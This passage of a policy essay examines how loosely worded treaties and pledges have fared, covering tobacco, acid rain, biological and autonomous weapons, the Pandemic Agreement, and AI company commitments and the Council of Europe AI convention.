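| Mark cigarette packets | 70% |
| Require companies to check their customers | 44% |
| Share enforcement information with other members | 41% |
| Give other members legal assistance | 22% |

Governments mostly carry out the duties they can fulfil alone, and do less of the cooperation that was the protocol's main purpose. The figure for legal assistance may understate compliance, since a country can't give assistance that nobody has requested.

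Many of the protocol's members appear to have missed its deadline for marking cigarette packets, which was September 2023 for the first members. That year, 57 per cent of members told the WHO FCTC Secretariat that they had a tracking system. In 2025, about 29 of the 46 reporting members put a unique identifier on each packet. Some of those are European Union countries, which already had to do so under EU law.

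There is little evidence on whether the protocol has reduced smuggling. In 2023 only 24 per cent of the convention's members had figures on the illicit share of their tobacco market, so most governments couldn't detect a change. The best example is Montenegro, which ratified the protocol in 2017. In 2021 it banned the storage of tobacco in the free-trade zone of its main port, a known source of smuggled cigarettes. The illicit share of the market fell from 51 per cent in 2019 to between 21 and 26 per cent in 2022.

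Such a large fall soon after the ban suggests that the ban worked. It is weaker evidence of the protocol's effect, because Montenegro's bid to join the European Union gives it another reason to control smuggling. The secretariat also chose Montenegro as a success story, so other members' results are probably less impressive.

### Two studies of smoking

The WHO FCTC Secretariat estimates that tobacco use among people aged 15 or older, averaged across the convention's members, fell from 29 per cent in 2005 to 20 per cent in 2022. But smoking was already falling in many countries before 2003, so the figures don't show how much of the decline the convention caused.

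Hoffman and colleagues tested that in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption*, published in the *BMJ* in 2019. They collected figures on cigarettes smoked per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, which together accounted for more than 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. They fitted a trend to the years before 2003 and checked whether it changed afterwards. They also used the data from before 2003 to forecast later consumption, and compared the forecast with actual consumption. They found no significant change in the global trend with either method.

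The global result combined opposite changes in different groups of countries. In high-income and European countries, yearly consumption was more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult lower than expected without the treaty, while in Asia and in low- and middle-income countries it was more than 500 higher. The treaty is very unlikely to have caused the increase. Rising incomes and the industry's search for new customers are likelier causes. The estimates for groups of countries must therefore include influences other than the treaty, much as the British figures did in Almer and Winkler's study of Kyoto. For the same reason, the lower consumption in rich countries isn't good evidence that the treaty reduced smoking.

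Gravely and colleagues' *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures* (2017) examines policies rather than the treaty's date. It covers 126 countries, 116 of them members of the treaty, and five measures: taxes, smoke-free places, warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. It compares the number of measures each country introduced at the strictest level between 2007 and 2014 with the change in smoking there between 2005 and 2015. Each additional measure was associated with a fall in smoking of about 1.6 percentage points, or 0.9 after adjusting for region, income and treaty membership. Average smoking fell from 24.7 per cent in 2005 to 22.2 per cent in 2015.

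The two teams tested different things, so their findings don't contradict each other. Strict measures may reduce smoking even if the treaty caused few governments to adopt them. Many governments might have acted without the treaty, and many others joined it and then did little.

The two teams also weighted countries differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the world's countries adopt strict measures and smoking there falls by 10 per cent more than elsewhere. A study that gives every country equal weight, as Gravely and colleagues' did, will find a clear difference. But if those countries smoke only a fifth of the world's cigarettes, global consumption will end up only 2 per cent below its earlier trend. A drop of that size, spread over a decade, would be very hard to see in Hoffman and colleagues' data. Their method is also better at detecting a sudden change than a gradual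 one, and the treaty's deadlines and guidelines arrived over more than ten years.

Gravely and colleagues' result also has a weakness. Some of the decline in smoking may have helped to cause the laws, because governments find it easier to pass strict laws where smoking is already becoming unpopular.

It is unclear how far the treaty caused governments to adopt the measures. The number of countries requiring graphic warnings rose from 9 in 2007 to 110 in 2025, although the treaty uses only the word "may" for them. But Bloomberg Philanthropies, an American foundation, began funding tobacco control around the world in 2007, and WHO launched a campaign for the same measures a year later. The treaty's deadlines could help separate these influences. Each member had three years after joining to introduce warnings, and members joined in different years. If the deadline matters, new warning laws should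 cluster just before each member's own date, whereas a worldwide campaign would affect all members at about the same time.

### The 2025 conference

Progress had slowed by the time the members met in Geneva in November 2025. In *Report Reveals that Tobacco Control Treaty Progress is Slipping*, Hagen, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) credit the treaty with 118 million fewer tobacco users but say the world will miss its target for reducing tobacco use. PAHO counted only three countries that had raised taxes to the recommended level since 2022. Georgia, New Zealand and Sweden had cut taxes on some tobacco products.

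National laws were still changing quickly. At least 79 members passed or amended tobacco laws in 2023 and 2024. The Maldives went well beyond the treaty's requirements by banning access to tobacco for everyone born from 2007 onwards. The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control's *COP11 Marks Critical Progress in Global Tobacco Control* (2025) welcomed stronger policy standards but said that members still had major difficulties carrying out their existing duties.

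The conference did little to strengthen the weakest clause. Its decision on funding, published by WHO FCTC (2025), urges members "to consider strengthening" their use of tobacco taxes and to adjust the rates regularly. After twenty years, the convention still has no binding minimum tax. A protocol could set one, but it would bind only governments that ratified it, and those that keep tobacco taxes low would have the least reason to ratify it.

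## Sequences outside the three best-known cases

The ozone, climate and tobacco conventions are well known partly because each gained at least one protocol. Results have varied in four other cases where governments left something open in a treaty. In 1979 European states signed a loose convention on acid rain, and later added increasingly precise protocols. The 1972 ban on biological weapons still has no verification system. Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2014 without producing a treaty, and a 2025 agreement on pandemics cannot enter into force until governments finish an annex. Like the three best-known cases, these four aren't a random sample, so the one clear success among them can't be used to estimate how often treaties grow stronger.

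### Acid rain

In the 1970s Norway and Sweden were losing fish from their lakes because of acid that came largely from foreign power stations. They wanted binding cuts in sulphur emissions, but Britain and West Germany, two of the main sources, refused. The Soviet Union wanted an agreement with the West on almost any environmental subject, as part of détente. The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution satisfied all of them because it required so little. Its members "shall endeavour to limit and, as far as possible ...". The words "endeavour" and "as far as possible" weaken the commitment, and the convention set no figures and no date for a protocol.

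It did support a network of monitoring stations. Scientists combined the measurements with weather models to estimate how much of each country's pollution landed in each of the others.

| Protocol | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1985 | Cut sulphur emissions by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993 |
| Sofia, 1988 | Bring nitrogen oxides back to 1987 levels by the end of 1994 |
| Geneva, 1991 | In most cases, cut organic compounds that form smog by 30% by 1999, from a base year each state chooses |
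| Oslo, 1994 | Meet a separate sulphur limit for each country, in steps up to 2010 |
| Gothenburg, 1999 | Meet national limits for 2010 on four pollutants at once; a 2012 amendment added fine particles and targets for 2020 |

The Oslo Protocol was the first to base its limits on damage. Scientists estimated each area's critical load, which is the amount of acid its soil and lakes can absorb without harm. Negotiators then aimed to close about 60 per cent of the gap between that load and the actual pollution. If an area can absorb 5 units a year and receives 15, the gap is 10, and closing 60 per cent of it brings the pollution down to 9. Countries whose emissions fell on sensitive areas, or that could cut them cheaply, generally had to cut more. Britain accepted an 80 per cent cut by 2010. Nobody could have written such a rule in 1979, because the measurements and models didn't exist.

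The first protocol had a simpler cause. West Germany switched from opposing sulphur cuts to supporting them in 1982, after reports that its own forests were dying. Two years later, ten countries promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 per cent, and the Helsinki Protocol made that promise binding. Britain, Poland and the United States didn't sign it, but didn't stop the others. The signatories resembled the strict clubs that Downs prefers, except that they formed inside a loose convention.

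By 1993 the Helsinki Protocol's members had together cut their sulphur emissions by more than half, well beyond what the treaty required. Much of this would have happened anyway. France had already met the target by 1985, largely because it was replacing oil and coal with nuclear power. Emissions also fell by roughly a third in Britain and Poland, which had refused to sign. In 2005 the political scientists Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova compared members with non-members and found that the protocol had no discernible effect. In 2011 the economists Arild Aakvik and Sigve Tjøtta reached a similar result for both sulphur protocols.

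The evidence for the nitrogen protocol is more favourable. Bratberg, Tjøtta and Øines estimated in 2005 that its members' emissions fell about two percentage points a year faster than they would have without it. Over eight years that adds up to about 15 per cent, which is a lot for a protocol that required only a freeze. But the members may simply have been keener than other countries to reduce pollution, for instance by requiring catalytic converters in cars.

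The later protocols' effect is even harder to isolate because European Union law set similar limits that courts could enforce. Sulphur emissions in Europe are now well over 80 per cent below their 1980 level. Ammonia emissions, which come mostly from a very large number of farms, have fallen much less, although the Gothenburg Protocol limits them too.

The rules became much more exact, but it is unclear how much cleaner they made the air. The monitoring network probably contributed more than the convention's goal, whose effect Benveniste and colleagues rated as marginal. Negotiators needed the network's data to write the Oslo limits.

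### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 firmly bans its members from ever developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents of types or in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may need a small amount of a pathogen to test a vaccine, so the exception for protective work leaves some room for argument, but it can't justify tons of anthrax.

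Negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention included no way to verify compliance. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union or any other permanent member could veto an investigation. The United States accepted this partly because it had little to lose, since President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

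The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the weapons programme until 1992. The rule was clear, so vague wording did not cause this breach. As with oil discharges at sea, the difficulty was that outsiders couldn't see the breach.

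Members first tried to fix the problem by sharing information. In 1986 they agreed to report each year on laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the agreement wasn't legally binding, and for many years fewer than half the members sent reports. In 1995 they began negotiating a verification protocol. By 2001 the chairman had a full draft, under which members would have declared their most relevant laboratories, received visits from inspectors and allowed investigations of suspected breaches.

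The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. It argued that inspectors would not catch a determined cheat but might expose secrets of American companies and of the country's defences against biological attack. Other governments could have tried to conclude the protocol without the United States, but several had objections of their own.

The American argument about detection had some merit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5,000 laboratories could make a biological weapon and 5 do. Inspectors recognise 60 per cent of the guilty ones and wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the rest. They will suspect about 103 laboratories, of which only 3 are guilty. Most of these suspicions would need further investigation to settle. Still, inspections can deter cheating even if they can't prove it, because a government planning a secret programme would face a 60 per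 cent chance of attracting attention at each site, compared with very little chance under the existing convention.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also required its members to continue negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, which governments finished twenty years later. The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own inspectors, who by 2023 had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Chemical arsenals contained thousands of tons of material and were fairly easy to count once a state had declared them. But a state can grow a biological agent from a small sample when it needs it, so there may be no stockpile to find. Verification has limits for chemical weapons too, since Syria kept using them after it joined the convention.

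Efforts to revive verification of the biological weapons ban have made little progress. In 2022 members created a working group to strengthen the convention, including on verification, and asked it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on two less controversial bodies, one for scientific advice and one for technical cooperation. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and would develop an AI system to verify it. The working group missed its target date, and the convention still has no inspectors or verification protocol. Its next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

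### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which they adopted in 1980. It is a framework convention with five protocols, each covering a category such as landmines or blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

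In 2013 members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they held the first expert meeting in 2014. They set up a formal expert group in 2016. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a document from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). This meant listing what a text might contain without deciding whether the text would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript.

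Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then tried to move to real negotiations on AI weapons. In October 2026, they proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a draft protocol by 2028 instead. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

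A vote for a resolution commits a government to much less than a treaty would. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban, counts 130 countries worldwide in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). At the November conference, it counted 98 states, also a large majority, that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (Jurist, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*).

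The opponents were few but important. Le Poidevin (2026), in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, reported before the meeting that the United States and Russia, both arms producers, were likely to resist negotiations on binding rules. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

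The conference ended on 21 November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how members weakened the mandate in closed sessions over the conference's last few days.

| When | What the draft asked the expert group to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
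| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The account of who objected to which word also rests partly on what delegates said in the corridors. But other reports agree about the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Jurist adds that members will not decide whether the text is to be binding until the group has drafted it.

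The experts may now write an instrument, whereas the 2023 mandate covered only its elements. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. It is progress, but members have still not settled the dispute about legal force that they left open three years earlier, and either opponent can still veto a protocol in 2028. The opponents seem to want to remain free to develop these weapons, and two more years of drafting are unlikely to change that.

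Under the consensus rule, a small minority could stop the talks, but the rule doesn't make strict protocols impossible. In 1995 the same convention's members used it to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used such lasers widely. The great powers apparently thought they could do without these weapons.

Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties contain exact bans, but the United States, Russia and China haven't joined either. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably also start without these three countries. It might still discourage the use of autonomous weapons by making buyers, banks and allied armies reluctant to deal with them, but the states most likely to build the weapons would have no legal duty to stop.

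### The Pandemic Agreement

According to WHO, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement as a legally binding instrument on 20 May 2025. Its members could not agree on the most contested part, a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and the products made from them, so they left the details to an annex.

The system is meant to work as an exchange. A country that detects a dangerous pathogen shares samples and the genetic sequence quickly, and participating manufacturers share some of the vaccines, tests and medicines they develop. The agreement already says that in a pandemic these manufacturers are to give WHO access to a target of 20 per cent of their production, at least half of it as a donation. But this target has no effect until the annex specifies who takes part, through what contracts, and for which pathogens.

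Members planned to adopt the annex in May 2026 and missed that date. They made progress at a two-week meeting in November but did not finish, and now aim to adopt it at the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Governments can't sign or ratify any part of the agreement until the Assembly adopts the missing annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, compared with 40 for the tobacco convention. If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027 and ratification takes 21 months, as it did for tobacco, the agreement will become binding in about February 2029, almost four years after its adoption. Until then, even its less controversial duties, such as improving disease surveillance, don't bind anyone.

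Some of the open questions are technical. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Third World Network article *WHO*, reports that in September 2026 members were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part, what countries must do when they find a pathogen, and who should oversee the system. They hadn't even settled which pathogens the annex covers. The draft defined a "pathogen with pandemic potential" as one that can spread among humans and has "the potential to cause a pandemic emergency", so members could easily disagree about whether a newly found virus qualifies.

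The main dispute, though, is about who has to trust whom. Developing countries fear that they will hand over pathogens and wait for vaccines, as many of them did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African governments want access and benefits to have equal standing. Under their "federated model", samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and manufacturers could use them only after signing a data agreement with the country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Some other governments reply that manufacturers may get the sequences elsewhere. If they are right, the countries that supply the pathogens have less bargaining power than they think.

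Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's director-general, urged the negotiators to agree on a system that works and can "be strengthened as we learn from experience". This is the usual argument for starting with a modest treaty and improving it, but it works less well when one side of an exchange delivers first. A country can't take back a genetic sequence if it later dislikes the terms, so it has a good reason to insist on exact benefits before it shares anything. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because it expected no affordable vaccine in return. WHO's members didn't agree on a separate scheme for influenza until 2011.

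Negotiators made everything depend on the annex, so neither side could secure the parts it wanted and then lose interest in the rest. The ozone convention lacked this protection because it could enter into force without a protocol. But the arrangement also makes delay more damaging, and Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports that one of the agreement's architects is worried about delay. It is too early to count the agreement as a failure. If members adopt the annex in 2027, the gap will be two years, compared with six between the acid rain convention and its sulphur protocol.

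### Which conditions went with stricter rules

In the ozone case, outsiders could largely check production and trade, there were workable substitutes and a few large producers, and the negotiators had a voting rule. The next table compares the other four cases on the same points.

| | Acid rain | Biological weapons | Autonomous weapons | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check? | Yes, for large sources | Hardly | Hardly, since autonomy depends on software | Deliveries of vaccine, yes; use of sequence data, hardly |
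| Are there substitutes? | Cleaner fuels and filters | Other weapons | Remote control, at some military cost | Not relevant to the main dispute |
| Are there few key actors? | Fairly few power stations, but many farms | Few states, but many laboratories | Few leading military powers | Few large vaccine makers, but any country may find a pathogen |
| Can a majority set rules? | No | No | No | Yes, two-thirds can adopt a treaty |
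| Have stricter binding rules followed? | Yes | No | No | Not yet |

A voting rule was neither necessary nor sufficient. European governments wrote increasingly strict acid rain protocols without one. A two-thirds majority of the World Health Assembly can adopt a treaty but can't make the outvoted states ratify it. If the vaccine-producing countries rejected an annex, it would give other countries a right to very little vaccine. The United States, home to several of the largest manufacturers, has already left WHO.

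Having few key actors helps only if they are willing, or if others can put pressure on them. DuPont and its few rivals could expect to sell the substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Concentration makes autonomous weapons harder to regulate, because the few states that lead in developing them are the ones that object. The number of people who carry out an activity also matters, as in Morrow's comparison of the laws of war, and this may be why emissions from power stations fell much faster than those from farms.

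Ease of checking fits the outcomes better. Rules tightened for sulphur and for chemical weapons, which inspectors or instruments can measure in tons, and stalled for biological weapons. But ease of checking can sometimes change. Scientists learned to trace sulphur across borders partly because governments had paid for monitoring stations before they agreed on any cuts. Governments never had a comparable period of large-scale trials for biological inspections.

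The preferences of the states with most to lose mattered at least as much. West Germany supported sulphur cuts once it believed that its forests were dying, and the great powers gave up blinding lasers because they didn't much value them. American and Russian views on autonomous weapons have not yet shifted in a comparable way. With so few cases, we can't separate the effect of these preferences from that of verifiability, since governments may call a rule unverifiable when they don't want it.

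Willing states also gain much more from going ahead without the rest on some problems than on others. Sweden's lakes benefited from every ton of sulphur that West Germany stopped emitting, whatever Britain did. A country that gives up autonomous weapons while its likely enemy keeps them may be worse off, so it has reason to wait for the enemy to sign. This helps explain Downs's concession that strict clubs can fail in security matters. Such clubs may do better if members can protect one another or penalize outsiders.

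## The record of loosely worded AI commitments

AI companies have made voluntary pledges that no court can enforce and that they can withdraw at any time. States have signed a treaty and several non-binding declarations. Most of the evidence concerns the companies because the treaty is not yet in force.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to report publicly on what their models could do.

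The scope of the commitments was also loosely worded. The July text covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company whose next model matched but did not exceed the best one available could say that its promises did not apply to that model. The September text instead compared each new model with the company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76 per cent of the time. The group settled the rest by discussion and named ambiguous wording as a main source of disagreement.

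The average company satisfied 16 of the 30 items, or 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 25, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 4. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The average for that area is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results section. Only the lower figure is possible, since none of the other five companies met more than two of the area's three items.

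These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company gets no credit for an excellent programme for catching disloyal staff if it keeps the programme secret. Fourteen companies also got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that generate either.

Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, but they did not test whether companies kept specific promises more often than general ones. The individual scores they discuss suggest no simple pattern.

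| Promise | Wording | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | Fairly specific | 16 |
| Set up or join a forum for sharing information | Specific | 16 |
| Report what the model should not be used for | Fairly specific | 15 |
| Test for every risk on a list | Specific | 2 |
| Share information with governments | Fairly specific | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Specific | 1 |
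| "Empower" trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0 |

Companies scored badly on the two vague promises, but also on three of the more specific ones. Effort and self-interest seem to explain the order better than wording does. A company that sells a model wants to advertise what the model can do, and joining a forum takes little effort. The researchers also scored vague promises leniently. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

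All 480 scores are public, so a better test is possible. Someone who had not seen the scores could sort the 30 items into firm and vague wording, then compare each company's scores on the two groups, as Linos and Pegram did for human rights agencies. The comparison would still be imperfect because some items are harder to meet than others.

The scores also cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did, because every company in the study had made them. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. Separating that effect from the influence of the pledges would require scores for the same companies before July 2023, or for similar companies that never signed.

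### The Seoul commitments and one late report

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. More joined later, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The Seoul signatories made one promise that was easy to check. Each would publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks, by the next summit, in February 2025. By the end of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had counted twelve of the twenty signatories with some form of such a policy. At least three of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there can't have caused those.

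The promise of "public transparency" about safety work was much looser. It set no date and did not say what a company must publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, free of charge, on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, a Google manager explained the missing report in April by saying that the company considered the release "experimental". A short report followed in mid-April. Google did not declare the model generally available until June.

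In an open letter that August, 60 British lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and complained that the report lacked detail about outside testing, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025). Google replied that it was fulfilling those commitments.

Both readings fit the text. The lawmakers could say that the public had been using the model for weeks before Google published anything about its safety. Google could say that it had reported two months before the full release, and that the pledge required nothing more. If the companies had promised a report "no later than the day on which members of the public can first use the model", Google would clearly have been in breach.

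Government testing led to a similar disagreement. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of the four had not given the British institute pre-release access by late April 2024. Google told TIME that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model (*60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*).

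Anthropic's pledge to pause failed in another way. Its 2023 policy said that it would stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities, one of the more definite promises any AI company had made. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment, arguing that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. Clearer wording could not have prevented this, because the promise was not binding. But the definite wording made the retreat obvious, whereas a company that had promised only to "take appropriate care" could have made the same change without revising its policy.

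Anthropic dropped the pledge for much the same reason that a country is reluctant to give up autonomous weapons while its likely enemy keeps them.

### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first binding treaty on AI. A 2020 study had suggested the framework form because detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to join, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

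Much of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) leaves the choice of action to each government. Members must take measures to promote reliable AI "as appropriate" and require testing before first use "where appropriate". They must also "assess the need" to ban uses they consider incompatible with human rights. The firmest duties are procedural. Each member must report within two years of joining and set up an independent body to oversee compliance.

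The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system became weaker during drafting. The first draft gave people a right to know this. The draft of July 2023 kept that right and added the option, "where appropriate", of dealing with a human instead. The final version dropped both the right and the human alternative. It says that members "shall seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context," people are notified, which limits the duty with both a soft verb and a caveat.

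Stoyanova argues that abstract wording doesn't have to mean weaker obligations. The European Court of Human Rights often consults other Council of Europe treaties, so it could use the AI convention to develop its own case law. Few framework conventions have that advantage, but it helps only with states that accept the court's authority, which the United States, Canada and Japan don't.

### Private companies and national security

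The early drafts covered AI activities by both public bodies and private companies. The United States wanted companies left out. The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote, so their bargaining power came from the threat not to join. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that these three, together with Israel and the United Kingdom, threatened not to sign if the treaty covered private companies.

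Under the compromise, every member must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the official commentary, these measures may be voluntary. *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, which observed the talks, concludes that a state could rely on non-binding codes or self-regulation. A binding treaty may therefore result in the same kind of company pledge that Wang and colleagues had trouble scoring.

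Each state has to declare its choice, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies. The European Union will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which its declaration doesn't name.

The convention also leaves out national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It mostly excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use. That exclusion matters a good deal for the most advanced models, because some of the feared accidents could happen while a company is training a model or testing it internally.

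All five states that had threatened to stay out have now signed. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan in February 2025. The timing fits the view that the concession on companies secured their signatures, but does not prove it, because the negotiators met in private and, as Stoyanova notes, each state's influence is hard to document. There is even less evidence about which signatures the security exemption secured. *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a December 2025 brief from the think tank GPPi, says only that both compromises were necessary for broad participation.

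The concessions have not yet led any of the five to ratify. By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, and only the European Union had ratified it. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. GPPi considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* gave a similar warning about the US Senate before the text was final. If the warning was right, the negotiators weakened the treaty for every party to win over a state that was never likely to be bound by it.

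The tobacco convention came into force 21 months after its adoption. The AI convention got one ratification in its first 29 months, although that one covers the EU's 27 countries. Loose wording evidently doesn't guarantee quick ratification. The conference of the parties can't meet until the convention is in force, so the delay also blocks the growth that defenders of framework conventions hope for.

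The EU's ratification probably changes little within the EU. The EU has said it will carry out the convention only through the AI Act and its other existing laws, so it will comply fully without doing anything new.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 a group of states and companies signed the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration on AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and says others may still join. A day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

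The sentence on outside testing contains two caveats. Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing today could reasonably read the second caveat as permission to continue.

The signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires nothing where no authority has done so. On serious incidents, they recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They agree to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, without saying when.

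In the declaration's most definite promise, developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. An inspector could check whether such a mechanism exists and works, but the declaration doesn't provide for inspections.

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration lacks force, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The declaration is less than a month old, so it is too early to know whether the signatories will keep it. Because it has no deadlines, it will also be hard to show later that they have failed to do so.

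### From pledges to domestic law

Defenders of loose pledges can point out that companies went on to publish safety policies that governments could compare, criticise and eventually turn into law. The White House commitments were also meant to be temporary, since the companies said they would follow them until regulation covered the same issues.

Two sets of rules from 2025 allow a test of this defence. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. California's SB 53 is a statute that applies to developers of the most advanced models and places its strictest duties on the largest developers.

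| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by February 2025 | Write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish one and follow it |
| Report on a new model | No date | To the AI Office, normally by release | To the public, by release |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
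| Who sets the limits on acceptable risk | The company | The company, which must justify them to the AI Office | The company |
| Penalty | None | Fines for breaching the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The safety framework clearly passed from the pledges into both sets of rules. In SB 53, the legislature notes that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that their reporting was uneven. This is good evidence that the pledges gave lawmakers a model to copy. The law also applies to large developers that never signed a pledge.

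The record is weaker evidence that the laws needed the voluntary pledges. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the White House commitments. California's legislators introduced a bill requiring written safety plans in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The governor vetoed it, and a milder bill, SB 53, passed a year later. Lawmakers were already trying to regulate, so the pledges probably influenced the content of the laws more than the decision to write them. Companies may also have used their voluntary policies to argue that strict laws were unnecessary, in which case the pledges helped weaken the laws.

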